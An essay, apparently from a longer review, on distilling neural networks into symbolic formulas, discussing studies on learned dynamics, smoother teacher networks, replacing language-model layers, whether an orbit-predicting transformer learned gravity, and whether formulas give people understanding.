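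Errors that always have the same sign are much worse than random ones. If a = 1, a constant error of 0.01 adds up to 100 over 10,000 steps. Random errors of the same size, equally likely to be positive or negative, would typically add up to about 1, because they mostly cancel.

A formula can also have a high R² while missing the part of the output that matters, as the nearly constant formulas for OPEN suggest. If the gradient accounted for only 1 per cent of the variance in an optimizer's output, a formula without the gradient could have an R² of 0.99 but couldn't train anything.

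A third problem, also seen in the racing programs, is that the data used for fitting may not include the states that matter. Even fitting around a single input doesn't avoid this. For one person in a census data set, a SLIME formula matched the network's prediction much better than a linear approximation did, but on other nearby points its error was 15.9, compared with 1.2 for the linear approximation.

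### A formula that fits better and simulates worse

Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, measured the performance gap between formula and network. They wanted to find inputs that make a control system break its safety rules, and they tested a simulated magnet that floats above a coil while a neural network controls the current. One rule required the magnet to settle close to its target position within two seconds of straying from it.

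Testing the real system can be expensive, so they first learned a model of it. They recorded how the magnet moved and trained a small network, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, to predict the rate of change at each moment. They then sampled the network's predictions and used PySR's engine to search for formulas with a complexity of up to 30.

The formula of complexity 30 had the lowest error on the rates of change. But when the researchers simulated the magnet's whole path with each formula and compared it with the recordings, a formula of complexity 23 did better. The longer formula's extra nodes presumably fit details that made little difference, or made the simulation worse, once errors began to accumulate.

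Kötz and colleagues therefore chose the formula with the lowest error on whole paths. They first removed any candidate that ignored the control input or became unstable in simulation. They also left logarithms and square roots out of the search, because these are undefined for some inputs and could crash the later steps. This precaution is easy to take and might help with other distilled formulas that produce invalid numbers.

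The formula was chosen using the same recordings that trained the network, so the shorter formula might not win on new paths. The published comparison also covers only one set of candidates, and the best complexity could differ in another run. Simulating each candidate is still a sensible test, and it takes far less computation than training an agent or a large network.

Once they had a formula, the researchers used an optimization program to look for an input signal that would break the rule, then tried that signal on the real system. If the rule held, they added the new recording to the data and trained again, running at most ten experiments. This helps with states missing from the data, because the new recording comes from a region that matters for the search.

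The method found a violation within four rounds in all ten runs on each of two versions of the settling rule. On a third rule, it succeeded in six of ten runs. A score below zero is a violation. In one example, the formula predicted a score of −2.13, and the real system scored −2.01.

They did not test the network in this role. Using the network would have avoided the errors introduced by distillation, but they expected the optimization to be much harder. The formula has exact derivatives that their optimization program can use, so it may be more useful than the network for this job even if it is slightly less accurate. Comparing prediction errors alone would not show this advantage.

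### Training a teacher that is easier to copy

Changing the teacher network can improve distillation. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, argue that ordinary networks learn functions with too many sharp changes for a short formula to fit. They trained networks to learn smoother functions and then distilled those networks.

Their main method penalizes the Jacobian, which is the list of slopes of the network's output with respect to each input. For the function 2x₁ − 3x₂, the Jacobian is (2, −3). Training minimizes

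average squared error + λ × average of the sum of squared slopes,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For this function, the squared slopes add up to 4 + 9 = 13, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 1.3. The network can reduce the penalty by responding less sharply to its inputs, but it then fits the data less closely.

A second version, called Lipschitz regularization, penalizes the maximum factor by which each layer's weights can stretch an input. This limits how steep the function can be anywhere, whereas the Jacobian penalty acts only at the training points, so the network can still change sharply elsewhere.

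Dhar and colleagues tested both methods on 20 data sets, with 50 trials on each. They measured how well the distilled formulas predicted the real data. The Jacobian penalty raised the average R² by 0.053, and the Lipschitz penalty by 0.036. The table shows some of the results.

| Data set | Ordinary teacher | Jacobian penalty | Lipschitz penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Cycle Power | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.909 |
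| Auto MPG | 0.749 | 0.762 | 0.758 |
| Diabetes | 0.370 | 0.399 | 0.389 |
| mu284 | 0.437 | 0.673 | 0.592 |
| FIFA | 0.111 | 0.335 | 0.325 |
| Cholesterol | 0.007 | 0.214 | 0.066 |
| Places | 0.046 | 0.077 | 0.070 |
| Brazilian Houses | 0.014 | 0.041 | 0.040 |

Formulas from Jacobian-penalized teachers did better than those from ordinary teachers on all 20 data sets, but usually not by much. The median gain was about 0.028, and three data sets (mu284, FIFA and Cholesterol) accounted for more than half of the total gain. Many formulas were still poor, with an average R² below 0.5 on 14 data sets, compared with 15 for ordinary teachers.

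The comparison also has some problems. The researchers tried eight values of λ for each penalty and used the training data to pick the best model. If that means they chose among eight finished formulas, the smoother teachers had eight chances to produce a good formula, while the ordinary teacher had one. A random search tends to do better with more attempts, even if the penalty has no effect.

The printed statistics are also slightly inconsistent. The gains listed for the 20 data sets average 0.059, not the reported 0.053. The reported overall p-value is 4.77 × 10⁻⁷, but the test used can't give a value below about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ for 20 pairs. Perhaps the summary used a slightly different list of data sets. These discrepancies don't change the direction of the result.

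We can't tell whether a formula performs as well as its network without knowing the network's own accuracy, which Dhar and colleagues give for only two other data sets. On California Housing, the ordinary network had an R² of 0.77, which fell to 0.63 with a Jacobian penalty of λ = 0.1 and to 0.56 with λ = 0.3. They call the network's loss of accuracy small, but a fall from 0.77 to 0.63 is large, although the weaker penalties they tried in the main experiment would reduce accuracy less. Symbolic regression applied directly to the data had an R² of 0.43.

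A smoother, less accurate teacher can still produce a better formula, because the formula could never have reproduced the details that smoothing removes. Some of the formulas' weakness probably also came from the search, since the main experiment used a simple program, gplearn, with 1,000 formulas, ten generations and only the four basic arithmetic operators. A repeat with PySR, on California Housing only, showed the same broad trade-off between smoothness and accuracy. None of the 20 problems feeds predictions back into later inputs, so it is still unknown whether smoother teachers would help with optimizers or simulations.

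*FEAT-KD* (Fong and Motani, 2025) distills its teacher in pieces. The teacher is TabNet, a network for tabular data that selects a few columns at each of its internal steps. *FEAT-KD* searches for a short formula for each step using only the selected columns, so each search has few inputs. It then fits a weighted sum of the formulas to the real target. Fong and Motani report accuracy competitive with TabNet's. Because the weights are fitted to the real target, this result doesn't show how accurate the formulas would be if they were fitted only to copy TabNet.

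### Replacing layers of a language model

Tan and colleagues tried using distillation to make a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, faster. Each of its 28 layers contains a block that expands 1,536 numbers to 8,960, transforms them, and reduces them to 1,536 again. These blocks account for much of the model's computation.

The researchers compressed each block's inputs and outputs and fitted the formulas to 6,000 recorded examples. They distilled all 28 blocks separately, ranked them by how much replacing each one harmed the model, and made the least harmful replacements first. They did not retrain the model afterwards.

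The table shows how much each of three treatments harmed the model, measured by the rise in perplexity. The original model's perplexity was 10.79, so it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 11 possible next words. "Compression only" compresses the inputs and outputs but keeps the original block, and "deletion" removes the block.

| Blocks changed | Formulas | Compression only | Deletion | Speed gain with formulas | Memory saved |
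|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 9.8% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 3.42 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 12.6% | 13.4% |
| 6 | 4.26 | 5.64 | 5.67 | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% | 18.7% |

When up to three blocks were replaced, the formulas lowered performance almost exactly as much as compression alone. Most of the loss therefore came from reducing the dimension before the search, and better formulas would not have helped much. When more blocks were replaced, the formulas did less harm than the original blocks running on compressed data. One possible reason is that the original blocks were not trained on inputs distorted this way, while the formulas were fitted to compressed inputs and respond to them more smoothly.

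Deleting blocks is the more informative comparison. Removing the least important block raised perplexity by 0.57, and replacing it with formulas raised it by 0.44, so the formulas recovered only about a fifth of what the block contributed. When four or seven blocks were replaced, the formulas recovered about a third. Deletion also gave nearly the same gain in speed, so almost all of the gain came from removing the blocks.

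The losses also compound. Tested one at a time on a separate set of text, the first seven replacements raised perplexity by a total of about 3.2. Together, they raised it by 6.4. For ten blocks, the separate increases total about 4.9, but the combined increase was 19.7. Each block receives the output of the ones before it, so its input includes their errors.

Three blocks were much harder to replace than the rest. In 25 of the 28 layers, replacing one block raised perplexity by less than 1.3. Perplexity rose by 107 in the first layer, with about 90 of that due to compression. In the second layer, compression added 4.8 and the formulas added 1,982. An average over the easy layers would have hidden this failure, which could have ruined the whole model if the researchers had replaced every block.

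Tan and colleagues write that models with one to seven replaced blocks offer the best trade-offs between speed and perplexity among open models of similar size. Their measurements support this only for one to four blocks. With five replaced, the model had a perplexity of 14.21 and processed 5,302 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while Meta's Llama-3.2-1B had the same perplexity and processed 6,048. Llama-3.2-1B was also faster and had lower perplexity than the versions with six and seven blocks replaced. The two model families divide text into tokens differently, so their perplexities aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who needed that much speed would probably do better to start with the smaller Llama model.

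## Is the recovered formula the true mechanism?

The "true mechanism" can mean the steps the network uses to compute its outputs or the law that produced its training data. A close fit to the network's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a formula is either one.

A formula can have perfect fidelity to a network's outputs and still be wrong about the steps the network takes. For example, one program might add up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another computes n(n + 1)/2. Both return 5,050 for n = 100, and they agree for every other n, so someone with only a table of inputs and outputs couldn't tell which program made it. If the first program made the table, n(n + 1)/2 would fit every entry but misdescribe how the program works.

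For the law behind the data, the trouble is usually the range of the sample. Compare sin x with x − x³/6:

| x | sin x | x − x³/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4794 | 0.4792 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.141 | −1.5 |

Between −0.5 and 0.5, the sine and the polynomial never differ by more than 0.0003. If the data stop there and the teacher network's own errors are around 0.001, both formulas fit its outputs about equally well. The search settings may then determine which one is returned. PySR's default operators don't include sine, so a default search would return something like the polynomial even if the law were a sine wave.

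### Accurate orbits, five different laws

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned gravity. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as a vocabulary, so predicting an orbit became like predicting the next word. Then they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters.

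Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Its average squared error a hundred steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

This accuracy doesn't require Newton's law, since Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses before anyone had a theory of gravity. So the researchers looked at the network's inductive bias, the kinds of function it tends to learn when several fit the data. They fine-tuned it (continued its training on a new task) to output the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. The new training data came from 9,000 systems with one planet each, plus two points from each of 1,000 test systems.

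They then took 1,000 of the model's force predictions for the test systems and ran PySR on them, with the planet's mass m₁, the star's mass m₂ and the distance r as inputs. They did this five times, with a new random sample each time.

| | Formula for the force, apart from overall scale |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
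| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three of the five leave out distance altogether.

As a check, Vafa and colleagues ran the same PySR search on predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. This method estimated each force by averaging the forces in the two most similar training examples. The search returned Newton's law for all five samples, so it could find the law from this kind of data.

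They also tried an easier setting, with two bodies of similar mass in every system and two known forces from each orbit. The search returned m₁e^(−r). This correctly grows with one mass and falls with distance, but it leaves out the other mass and falls much too fast. Between r = 5 and r = 10, the true force drops by a factor of 4, while this formula drops by about 150.

### What the five formulas describe

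These formulas all describe the predictions of the fine-tuned model. The original network had no output for force, so the formulas can't show that it contained nothing like gravity. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this. They studied how the network learns a new task and deliberately left aside what its fixed weights encode.

They write that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But their appendix describes a single fine-tuned model and five random samples of its predictions, and one fixed function can't follow five different laws. More likely, the model's force predictions have no short formula in m₁, m₂ and r, and the search returned five poor approximations to the same complicated function.

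The formulas themselves support the same conclusion. In the simulations, planets have masses between 0.0000001 and 0.001, where the Sun's mass is 1. If the masses entered the search in those units, the formula for sample 2 is effectively constant, equal to 0.5403 to four decimal places for every planet. The formula for sample 4 varies too rapidly with mass. For a planet of mass 0.0001, raising the mass by 0.1% takes the sine through more than one and a half cycles. Formulas like these carry almost no information about the model, and the researchers list them without their errors.

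The negative result still holds, because a model that organized orbits by mass, distance and velocity should have learned forces easily from 9,000 examples. In a broader test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small data sets whose outputs were simple functions of those quantities. The fine-tuned network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

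Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest one thing the network might have learned instead. They trained networks on sequences of moves, and nearly all of the moves these networks then predicted were legal. When fine-tuned to output the whole board, a network often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Training had preserved the information needed to predict the next move and little more. A network that only has to predict a planet's next position may likewise learn little more than that prediction requires.

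### Two replies

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning damaged what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment both with fine-tuning and with the trained weights left unchanged. For the second method, they recorded the numbers inside one of the later layers and fitted a weighted sum of them to the true force, a technique called linear probing. They tested each method on 50 sets of solar systems outside the training range.

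| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, network unchanged | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Linear probe on the raw input, no network | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

So the original network did contain information about force, and fine-tuning made it harder to extract. When Internò and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the probe's output, they got 1/r² plus a leftover term in r and m₂. They call this recovering the inverse-square law, which is only partly right, because the formula omits the planet's mass and so has no product of the two masses.

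A probe also learns from the true forces, so its success shows that a weighted sum of activations can extract the force, not that the network uses it. The comparison with raw input doesn't fully settle this. Force is a nonlinear function of position, so a weighted sum of coordinates was bound to do badly. An untrained network also computes nonlinear functions of its input, but their table doesn't include one as a comparison.

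Their account of the damage is only partly convincing. After fine-tuning, the best correlation between the most-changed neurons and a planet's distance fell by about 0.15. They call this erasure and say the model could no longer express the correct law, but the model could easily still represent distance after a fall of that size. They also blame narrow training data, saying that every star had the same mass. That fits the part of the original study that used our own solar system, but not the 9,000 systems behind the five formulas, for which Vafa and colleagues describe drawing star masses between 0.5 and 5.

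Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction, by making a network appear to have already known something it learned during the test. Internò and colleagues examined networks that had been trained on simulated supernova explosions and all predicted them poorly. A probe of the unchanged network estimated the gas's energy with an error of 140 per cent, while full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent.

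Their own method gave a good formula for a simulated layer of turbulent gas, where energy came out as 1.48 times pressure and the theoretical value is 1.5. For a red supergiant star it gave 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where P is pressure, ρ is density and v is the gas's speed towards or away from the star's center. They call the second term a correction for kinetic energy and cite its correct units as support. But they had set PySR to penalize formulas with inconsistent units very heavily, so any term that survived would have had the right units. They were also predicting internal energy, which excludes the energy of the gas's bulk motion. The term may just happen to vary with the errors.

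The other reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), attributes the problem to how the positions were encoded. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training as an unrelated list of random numbers, so the network has to learn which bins are close together. In the network that Vafa's team released, the best weighted sum of those numbers matched the true coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Distances calculated from such inaccurate coordinates would be poor, and gravity depends on distance. The network may store positions more accurately in a form that a weighted sum can't recover, but the paper shows that with other settings, a weighted sum can recover them well.

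Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on single planets, with plain coordinates as input, and varied how many past positions the networks could use. They probed each network for the force and for the parameters of the orbit's ellipse, such as its length and width.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

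The network's internal numbers match Newton's description when it is given two positions and Kepler's when it is given 100. Its long-range predictions are more accurate with 100 positions, because fitting one curve through many points averages out noise.

This is the clearest example of how the two senses of "true mechanism" can differ. Gravity produced the data in both cases. If the probes are reliable, a faithful formula for the second network would describe an ellipse, and it would correctly describe the network without being the law of gravity.

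### How much of the answer does the structure supply?

Tan and colleagues contrast Vafa's transformer with Cranmer and colleagues' graph networks, whose messages turned out to be forces. They attribute the difference to the structure built into the graph networks. Vafa and colleagues don't dispute this and call adding such structure a promising approach.

The objection, which Liu and colleagues put in their opening paragraph, is that strong assumptions of this sort "bake in" the physics. They present their own assumption, that the future depends only on the immediate past, as a minimal one. It is weaker than supplying Newton's second and third laws, as Lemos and colleagues did for the solar system, but it supplies a good deal. For a short time step, a planet's motion follows

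next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration.

The time step in their data is 0.2, so the last term is 0.04 times the acceleration. A network that receives only the current and previous positions already has the first two terms and only has to compute the acceleration. The researchers chose two positions because they knew Newton's equation has this form. Someone who didn't know it would have had to try several history lengths, and choosing among them by prediction error would have led to the long history and the ellipses.

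Training the same network design on different data can show how much of a recovered formula comes from the design's assumptions. One graph network design gave a spring law for springs and an inverse-square law for inverse-square forces, so the dependence on distance came from the data. However, the researchers assumed that forces act between pairs of particles and add up. If the particles had also interacted in threes, the search would still have returned some law for pairs. The results therefore support the claim that the formula is the true law only on the condition that the forces are pairwise and additive.

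### A language model's arithmetic

In the cases so far, researchers hoped to find the law behind the data. When a language model does arithmetic, the true answer is already known, so any departure from it must come from the model or the method. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the 1s in six-digit binary strings. A short program extracted the final number from each reply, and PySR searched for a formula linking the numbers in the question to that number.

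For multiplication, as mentioned earlier, it chose the correct product plus a correction involving a sine:

x₀x₁ + x₁ / (1.66 − 31.3 sin(x₀)).

For 484 × 726 the second term is about −165, or 0.05 per cent of the true answer of 351,384. If this term is real, the formula has revealed a small, regular error that a simple score of right and wrong answers would not show. It is easy to believe that a model this small makes errors, but more doubtful that they follow a sine wave.

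The researchers let PySR take the sine only of a single variable or constant. This fixed the wave's period at 2π, about 6.28, which has no obvious connection to how people or networks handle decimal digits. The formula also makes an odd prediction at x₀ = 132, where the denominator is almost exactly zero. Even allowing for the rounding of the printed constants, the second term is at least 100 times x₁, so the formula's answer to 132 × 726 misses the true 95,832 by more than 70,000. Giving the model this problem would be a good test of whether the formula describes it.

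Counting was the only task for which the correct equation didn't appear on the Pareto front. The chosen formula uses only the first four of the six digits, so it gives the same count whether the string ends in 00 or 11. For 000000 it gives about −4.8. Tan and colleagues suggest a link to theorems about what transformers can't count, but those theorems concern strings of any length. There are only 64 strings of six digits, and a table of the model's 64 answers would describe it better than the formula does.

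Even a perfect formula here would describe only how the answer depends on the question. The model writes its reply one token at a time, sometimes with intermediate steps, and the data contain nothing about what happens inside it. Similarly, *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the same result as a program that adds the integers from 1 to *n*, but it doesn't describe the program's steps.

### When the data allow more than one law

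Sometimes no method can recover the true law, because several laws fit the data equally well. For example, a planet moving in a circle of radius 1 at speed 1 has an acceleration towards the center of v²/r = 1. An inverse-square force, 1/r², gives that value at r = 1, and so does a spring-like force equal to r. More measurements of this orbit won't distinguish the two laws, however precise they are, but measuring a second orbit at r = 2 would, because the two forces there are 0.25 and 2.

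A law is identifiable if the available data fit only that law. In *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026) study equations that describe how a quantity changes over space and time. They search a family of formulas built from fractions of polynomials and chosen functions such as sine, and they assume that some law in the family fits. They prove that their method recovers such a law as the measurements become complete and free of noise. If several laws fit, the method selects the one with the smallest penalty on its constants, which can favor short formulas. To guarantee that this is the true law, they must also assume that the true law is identifiable.

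That condition can fail in ordinary cases. Morina and colleagues cite work showing that a randomly chosen system of linear equations with mostly zero coefficients has a real chance of being unidentifiable. They also cite a recent result that a system's equations are, in general, discoverable from data only if the system is chaotic. This may be because a chaotic path keeps visiting new combinations of values, so fewer wrong laws fit all of it. Even when a system's equations are discoverable in principle, a method may not find them. For example, the formulas distilled from a network trained on the Lorenz system, which is chaotic, were not the true equations.

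A teacher network will produce an output for any input, so unlimited queries can determine the function it computes, but they add nothing to what the original data contain about the law. For example, a network trained only on the orbit at r = 1 will produce an output at r = 2. That output depends on the network's inductive bias, because the data never covered that case.

A related problem is that many different models can predict about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, which Vafa and colleagues trace to a 2001 article by Leo Breiman. Training the same network again from different random weights may produce another function with the same accuracy, and distilling that function may produce another formula. This is harmless, and even helpful, if someone only wants a usable replacement, because the more good models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is short.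 But it also means that a good fit is not enough to show that a particular formula is the true one.

### Tests that separate the cases

**Known-answer controls.** The simplest check is to run the whole procedure on a case where the answer is known. The control in the orbit study tested PySR but not fine-tuning. A fuller control would fine-tune a transformer that already represents force, such as the two-position network of Liu and colleagues, and check whether the procedure recovers Newton's law. If it didn't, the five strange formulas would be weak evidence about the original network. Running the procedure on an untrained network is also important, because any law found there came from the procedure.

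**New samples and new seeds.** Repeating the search on other points from the same network, or with another random seed, shows whether the formula depends on luck in the search. The five orbit formulas fail this test. Passing it is only modest evidence, since a search without sine among its operators could return the same polynomial every time. Training new teacher networks from different random weights is more informative but takes much more computation. A formula that recurs across these networks is more likely to reflect the data, or the structure that all the networks share. If the aim is to describe one network, getting different formulas from the others doesn't count against the formula.

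Extrapolating beyond the sampled range quickly distinguishes sin x from x − x³/6. A formula proposed as a law of nature should be tested there against new measurements, while one proposed as a description of the network should be tested against the network's own outputs. If the network is wrong outside the sampled range, no formula can pass both tests.

A well-chosen input can also distinguish two ways of computing the same thing. If something knocked a planet sideways halfway along its recorded path, a network that uses only the last two positions should predict accurately again within a couple of steps. A network that fits one ellipse to all 100 positions would be mixing points from two different ellipses, so its predictions would probably stay inaccurate for much longer.

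The most direct evidence about a network's steps comes from interventions, in which researchers change a number inside the network and check whether the output changes as the formula predicts. They usually describe the network as a set of circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such work, explains a circuit as a graph of components that shows how each one affects the others.

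The two-position network is easy to test. At distance 1 from the Sun, in the units of those simulations, the acceleration is 1, and it moves the next position by about 0.04. A researcher could alter the network's internal numbers so that the probe reads twice the force. If the network uses that quantity, the predicted position should shift about 0.04 further towards the Sun. If the prediction doesn't change, the probe found a number that the network doesn't use. Liu and colleagues relied on probes alone, so their Newtonian network has not yet been tested this way.

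Passing an intervention test would not prove that the explanation is unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough to list every candidate explanation. It found several circuits that reproduced the same behavior and several ways to interpret a single circuit. More than one algorithm matched the network's internal causes and effects, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network. An intervention can therefore rule out a formula that describes the wrong steps, but more than one formula may pass.

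## Does a formula give people an understanding of a machine-found design?

A person can read a formula without understanding the design behind it. DPO, for example, is a penalty that Lu and colleagues wrote by hand to imitate a learned one. Anyone with a calculator can compute it for a given probability ratio r and advantage A, but an engineer who wants to change the algorithm also needs to know what its constants do. The constant β controls how far training lets the probability of a bad-looking action fall before pushing it back up. For an advantage of −1, doubling β from 0.6 to 1.2 lowers this turning point from about r = 0.56 to about r = 0.41, so the agent gives up on such actions more readily.

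The engineer can work all of this out from the formula, but not why pushing the probability back up helps an agent learn, or in which environments it would do harm. Answering those questions requires theory or experiments on agents.

### What counts as understanding?

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every experiment. They argue that scientists would still want to know how it reached its predictions. The philosopher Carl Hempel considered this kind of understanding subjective, a psychological by-product of science that philosophers could ignore.

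Krenn and colleagues prefer a later account by Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, which lets other people test whether someone understands. On this account, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations.

Momentum passes this test. An engineer who knows the method correctly expects updates to grow when the gradients keep the same sign and to shrink when the sign alternates. With a decay of 0.9, a gradient of 1 at every step builds up to a total of 10, while gradients that alternate between 1 and −1 leave a total that alternates between about 0.53 and −0.53.

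De Regt and Dieks add that intelligibility depends on the scientists and their context. One of the formulas that Zheng and colleagues distilled has an extra term that depends on whether the last two gradients had the same sign. Some readers would find this term mysterious, while others would remember Rprop, an optimizer from the early 1990s that takes larger steps when successive gradients have the same sign and smaller steps when they don't.

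A discovery can be useful without adding to understanding. Krenn and colleagues give the example of a computer that finds the best possible battery material. If chemists can't use the underlying principle elsewhere, the discovery gives them a better battery without improving their understanding of chemistry.

With ammonia, by contrast, researchers came to understand a computer's result. Computer searches at high pressure found a stable crystal with alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄, where researchers had expected densely packed NH₃. They made sense of it by connecting it to something they already knew, the spontaneous ionization that is common in acid-base chemistry. The idea became a general principle that chemists can apply to other materials under pressure without a simulation. Krenn and colleagues expect readable formulas to be useful in the same way.

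### A formula that came before its explanation

Max Planck's radiation law of 1900 fitted the data before anyone could explain it. A hot object gives off radiation at many frequencies, and physicists wanted a formula for the energy at each one. The best candidate, Wien's law, worked at high frequencies, but new measurements in Berlin showed that it failed at low ones. In October 1900, Planck found a formula that behaved correctly at both ends. Apart from constant factors, the two laws are

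Wien: ν³ × e^(−x), Planck: ν³ / (e^x − 1),

where ν is the frequency and x is a constant times the frequency divided by the temperature. At x = 5 they differ by less than 1 per cent. At x = 0.1 Planck's formula gives about ten times as much energy.

Readers could already learn from the formula that at low frequencies the energy rises in proportion to the temperature, because e^x − 1 is close to x when x is small. But nobody knew why the formula should contain the "− 1".

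In December, Planck derived the formula by assuming that the material's oscillators hold energy only in units of size hν, where h is a new constant. This gave his two fitted constants a physical meaning. Although his data came from heated cavities, he used the constants to calculate the charge of the electron to within 3 per cent of the modern value. Einstein later used energy units to explain how light knocks electrons out of metal and why cold solids take less heat to warm up. Even so, Planck was unsure for years whether the units were real.

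DPO is in roughly the position of Planck's formula in October 1900, before Planck could explain it. Its constants, 2 and 0.6, have no known meaning beyond their effects in the formula. But Planck's formula described nature, so there was an explanation to find. A learned optimizer may work because of several unrelated behaviors that suited its training tasks, and then no single explanation would account for why the formula works.

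### What readers can do with a formula

A reader can sometimes see that a formula is wrong before anyone runs it. A specialist can see in a few minutes that the optimizer formulas of Goldie and colleagues never reverse their updates, which would save a lot of computing time. However, the fault probably came from the search for a formula, so finding it teaches the reader very little about the teacher network.

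Readers can also check a formula against a theory, as with the distilled penalty that turned out to have the wrong slope. But even a useless penalty can meet the theory's conditions, so a reader who has checked them still doesn't know why the formula works well.

Proof has a similar limit, because a person can prove something about a formula without understanding it. A solver found the flaw in Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree, but its counterexample was a single starting position, which people could understand and use to fix the tree. So when a formula is simple enough for software to check, the counterexamples can help people understand it.

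The most common way to interpret a formula is probably to compare it with known methods. Zheng and colleagues recognized momentum and clipping in theirs, and their two measures allow rough comparisons between optimizers with the same inputs. The objection is that anything new the machine has found will be in the part of the formula that readers don't recognize, and they may dismiss it as fitting error. Sometimes it is fitting error, as with the products of three variables in the formulas distilled from the Lorenz network. The comparison can at least narrow the question to a term or two, which someone can then remove to see whether performance falls.

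### What a formula can hide

Fitted constants can make a formula behave differently from what its form suggests. Cranmer and colleagues described their dark-matter formula as scaling inversely with distance, but its large fitted exponent makes it behave more like a switch. If the people who found a formula can describe it this loosely, other readers will probably describe it even less accurately.

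The usual reply is that someone can plot the formula or simplify it, as Chen and colleagues did with Lion. Simplifying is worthwhile, but any change beyond pure algebra produces a new formula that needs its own test.

Short formulas may also leave out what made the design good. Leaving the heat map's spikes out of DPO did no harm. But DPO also lacks the late reversal that Jackson and colleagues found, so an engineer could learn from it that optimism about good actions helps, but not about the reversal. Running the formula in place of the network can show that something is missing on the tasks tested, but not what. Even if the formula does just as well on those tasks, whatever it left out may matter on others.

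A third objection is to explanations fitted after the fact. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that for serious decisions, such as those in healthcare and criminal justice, developers should build models that are interpretable from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She thinks such explanations are likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause great harm.

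A formula that matched the network on every input would make the network unnecessary. Otherwise, the formula is wrong on some inputs, and the people relying on it may not know which ones. For example, each of Tan and colleagues' SLIME formulas describes a network only near a single input, while the network still makes the decisions.

Her objection applies much less when the formula replaces the network. DPO is the algorithm that runs, so a reader who understands its formula understands what the algorithm does. Distillation is then a way of finding an interpretable model, with the network used only to guide the search. I think this answers the objection for the formula's behavior, but not for researchers' explanations of why the formula works, which are still fitted afterwards. For example, it is plausible that DPO is cautious about extreme advantages because they may be estimation errors,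 but testing this would mean training agents with more and less accurate advantage estimates and checking whether the caution matters more when the estimates are bad.

### Do readable models help people?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this on 3,800 people in four experiments. The participants, mostly without special expertise, estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its prediction alone or its weights as well. The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so the conditions differed mainly in what people could see of the model.

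People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what the model would predict. This is close to the ability that de Regt and Dieks ask for. But they didn't follow the model's predictions more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-feature model, even though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate on average.

People who could see the model's weights were also worse at catching a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so when the researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the bathrooms alone added $1,050,000 to the predicted price. People who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't, even though the cause of the error was on their screens.

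| Experiment | People | What was different | Catching the mistake with visible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse than with hidden weights |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse than with hidden weights |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates first | Better than in the first two experiments |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a note about unusual apartments | Worse without the note, about the same with it |

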